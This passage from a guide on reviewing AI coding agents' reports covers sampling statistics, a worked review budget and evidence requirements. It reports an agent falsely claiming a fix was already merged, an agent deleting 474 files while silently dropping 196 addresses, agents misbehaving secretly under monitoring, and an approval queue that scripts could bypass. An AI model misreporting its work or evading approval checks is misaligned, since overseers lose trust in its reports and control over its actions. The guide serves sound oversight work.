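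d depends on how the check could fail. When an AI compares a report with the execution record, d might be 0.6 with a simple request and 0.87 with a list of likely errors, based on the FaithDetector results. A check can also be least reliable when the reviewer needs it most. In Anand and Singh's model, a test that takes little effort may depend on the same tool as the work, so a fault in the tool can damage the work and also cause the test to miss the damage.

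In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests estimating L by asking what happens if the code breaks, how long the team will keep it, and how many people need to understand it. A mistake in a prototype for one user may do almost no harm, but the same mistake in a payment system could lose customers' money.

The loss from a wrong claim also depends on the decision it supports. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a new fix was "already on that PR". The team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent made the fix, so the merged version did not contain it. Anyone who believed the report could have released software without the fix. Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely, not only when something looks suspicious.

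Some evidence supports concentrating on selected cases. Jarmak cites an experiment in which people reviewed only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged. This improved detection by about 15% compared with reviewing everything, at the same low rate of false alarms. The experiment concerned agents that deliberately misbehave in secret, so the improvement may differ for ordinary software reports.

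### What a sample can show

A long report may contain dozens of minor claims with similar values of p, d, L and c. If they really are alike, a reviewer following the rule would check either all of them or none. Checking a sample first gives an estimate of p, which can help the reviewer decide.

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a sample without errors:

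Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Claims checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a reviewer checks ten claims and finds them all correct, the true error rate could still be one in four. If one of the ten is wrong, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 39%. These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only some errors should allow for a higher rate.

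The reviewer has to choose the claims at random, for example by numbering them and using a random number generator. The first ten claims in a report, or the ten that are easiest to check, may be more accurate than the rest. Sampling each kind of claim separately also helps, because 30 correct file names are little evidence that the explanations are right.

Factories face the same trade-off when they inspect deliveries. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspection, explains that inspectors distinguish good batches from bad ones better as they sample more of each batch, and do so perfectly only when they examine every item. A reviewer should therefore check every claim that could cause a large loss if wrong, and sample the rest.

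### The agent that deleted 474 files

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes a case from July 2026 in which every check passed but the work was incomplete. A user asked an agent to tidy a folder of their personal notes. The agent copied the web addresses from the notes into a table and deleted 474 files. In its report, the agent explained what the files had contained and which few it had deliberately kept.

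The owner found the report convincing but still checked the result. They counted the deletions, opened four of the files the agent had kept, compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes, and found no discrepancies.

Later that night, a separately written program extracted the addresses again and found 196 that were missing. The agent's method had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The complete table had 919 rows, so the first version lacked about a fifth of them. The owner could recover the addresses because the project's version history still held the deleted files.

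The eight rows had come from notes with a single address, which the agent's method handled correctly. Checking all 723 rows would not have revealed the missing addresses either, because they had no rows to check. For this error, d was zero however long the owner spent on the table.

Only a check that starts from the original notes could find the error. The owner could use a program that does not share the agent's method to list every address in every note, then compare each note-address pair with the table. Reading a random sample of whole notes would also have been better than reading rows, because with 90 affected notes, even eight notes chosen at random would probably have included one with a second address.

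Comparing totals does not catch every error. In the article's exercise with five invented notes, one faulty conversion replaces an address with a wrong one but leaves all the totals unchanged. Another loses an instruction about which entrance to use when it rains. Checking a list of web addresses would not reveal that loss, so someone has to decide beforehand what other information the conversion must keep. The owner acknowledges that recovering the 196 addresses did not prove that every useful idea in the notes had survived.

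Starting from the source can be quick. The same owner had a month-old list of 14 code repositories that needed converting. A recount took about two minutes and showed that some no longer needed it and that newer ones were missing from the list. Without the recount, the owner might have sent agents to do unnecessary work.

### Six hours for the invented report

Suppose the head of the shop's team has only six hours to review the invented report, and has to plan before knowing any of the results described earlier. The lead makes these rough estimates, with L, the expected saving and the cost all in hours:

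| Claim and check | p | d | L | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the test output and compare the commits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| D: compare the files the agent opened with the list of modules | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.25 |
| E: check the agent's reasons against the code and project history | 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 80 | 1.5 |
| C: extract the dependencies and compare them with the design | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
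| D: reproduce the two most serious defects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 each | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| B: interrupt a confirmation in a test copy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25 | 8 | 2.5 |
| D: reproduce the other ten defects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 each | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The first six checks take six hours. The last check isn't worth doing, since it would take 2.5 hours to save 1.8. Whoever fixes one of these ten defects will have to reproduce it anyway, so a false alarm will waste little of their time.

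Sentence A contains three claims about the agent's own work. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). But errors often occur together in the same report, so the lead uses 40%. Most of the other values are guesses.

The check on E could save the most time per hour of checking, because a mistaken decision could waste five weeks of one developer's time. But the lead starts with A and the coverage check for D, because those two checks take half an hour together, use the same execution record and can change the other estimates. For example, B and E become more doubtful if the payment tests did not run, and C becomes more doubtful if the agent never opened five of the modules.

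Before spending 2.5 hours on B, the lead tests how much the plan depends on the guesses. Checking E would be worthwhile even if the agent's reasons had only a 1% chance of being wrong. Checking B is worthwhile only if a false claim would do more than about eight hours' worth of harm, or 2.5 / (0.4 × 0.8). If a duplicate email would only annoy a few customers, the lead should skip the check on B and delete "duplicates cannot occur" from the report.

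Six hours leave a lot unchecked:

- The lead has not reproduced ten of the 12 reported defects.
- The coverage check can show that the agent had no basis for saying "no others remain", but estimating how many defects remain would take a second audit.
- One interrupted confirmation says little about other kinds of failure.
- The dependency tool may have missed some links.
- Nobody has built a trial version of the payments service.
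- The lead has not checked the diagrams and minor claims in the rest of the report.

The lead gives the team this list along with the results, so nobody mistakes six hours of review for approval of the whole document.

### What teams can require beforehand

#### Evidence for each claim

A team can ask an agent to put evidence beside every important claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. They have not tested whether this improves readers' decisions.

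Jarmak recommends starting with the claims that matter most and asking what evidence could show each one is wrong. For example, if an agent has changed who can access customer records, it could list the people the system should refuse and include a test for each. An explanation of why the new rules are secure would take longer to read and be harder to check.

The best evidence that such requirements work comes from *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026). In 64 runs, two Claude models worked on ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug or updating documentation. Some runs began with an ordinary request, and others with a written contract that specified the agent's permissions, the required tests and the evidence to report. AI reviewers scored the evidence in each report from one to five without knowing which kind of request the agent had received.

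| | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for evidence | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Reports that listed changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that stated known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Average time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |
| Average report length in characters | 769 | 1,661 |

The score for evidence rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. No agent in either group included a section on remaining risks. Four further runs used a template that required one, and all four included it.

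With contracts, the agents processed 13% more text and took 38% longer. Their reports were more than twice as long, which adds to the human reader's work. Every run passed the hidden tests with or without a contract, so the experiment could not show whether contracts improve work on harder tasks. The scores partly measure whether agents included the sections they were told to include, and a section on limitations may still leave out the most important limitation. The reviewers were also Claude models, and human reviewers might have scored the reports differently.

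Evidence needs checking too. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this with files of evidence about changes to computer networks. The researchers planted one defect in each of 24 files, using four kinds of defect, such as out-of-date data or output from a command that the agent had not declared. Two AI reviewers accepted all 24 files, while a simple program rejected them all. But the researchers had written the program to find exactly those four kinds of defect, and the reviewers were small models. Still, a team should use a program to check for any defect it can define precisely, such as a test result from the wrong commit.

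Requirements can also vary with the type of change. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners which team rule they would change. In a third of the 171 usable answers, practitioners proposed requiring evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database update. The survey recorded reviewers' preferences and did not test whether the rules work.

#### A list of what the agent did not examine

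An agent should also report which parts of the system it did not examine, but it may miss some without detecting it. The team therefore needs to list all the parts before the work starts. For the shop's audit, the list would cover all 12 modules and every place where outside data enters the system, and the agent would have to mark each item as examined or not examined.

In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) use this approach to check experiments on AI agents. They committed to a list of 30 runs before starting, and each run had to produce a signed record. When they withheld one record, the checking program reported that it could not confirm complete coverage. Without the original list, a reviewer could have mistaken the 29 valid records for the whole experiment.

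#### A person who answers for the decision

Some projects put responsibility on the person who submits the work. Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, voted against banning AI-generated code. Contributors don't have to disclose that they used AI, but they are responsible for reviewing and testing what they submit. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents said that before reviewing AI-written code, they wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it.

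This responsibility is becoming easier to leave unclear. GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests as well as review them, according to *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026). If one agent writes a change and another approves it, the team needs to have decided beforehand who is responsible for the result.

Studies have had mixed results on whether accountability makes people check automated advice more carefully. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported benefits among people who felt accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of hiring decisions in which reminding people that they were responsible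 did not help, but showing them several detailed ratings instead of one overall score did. None of these studies involved software reviews, but the hiring result suggests that a reviewer who is named as responsible also needs usable evidence.

The named person must also be able to stop the decision. Jarmak built a queue meant to hold certain agent actions until a person approved them, then found that some scripts could bypass it when a component was missing. At the shop, the lead can't meaningfully take responsibility for sentence E if developers are allowed to start separating payments before the review ends. A team can test its rule by having the responsible person reject a harmless change in a test copy and checking whether it still goes through.
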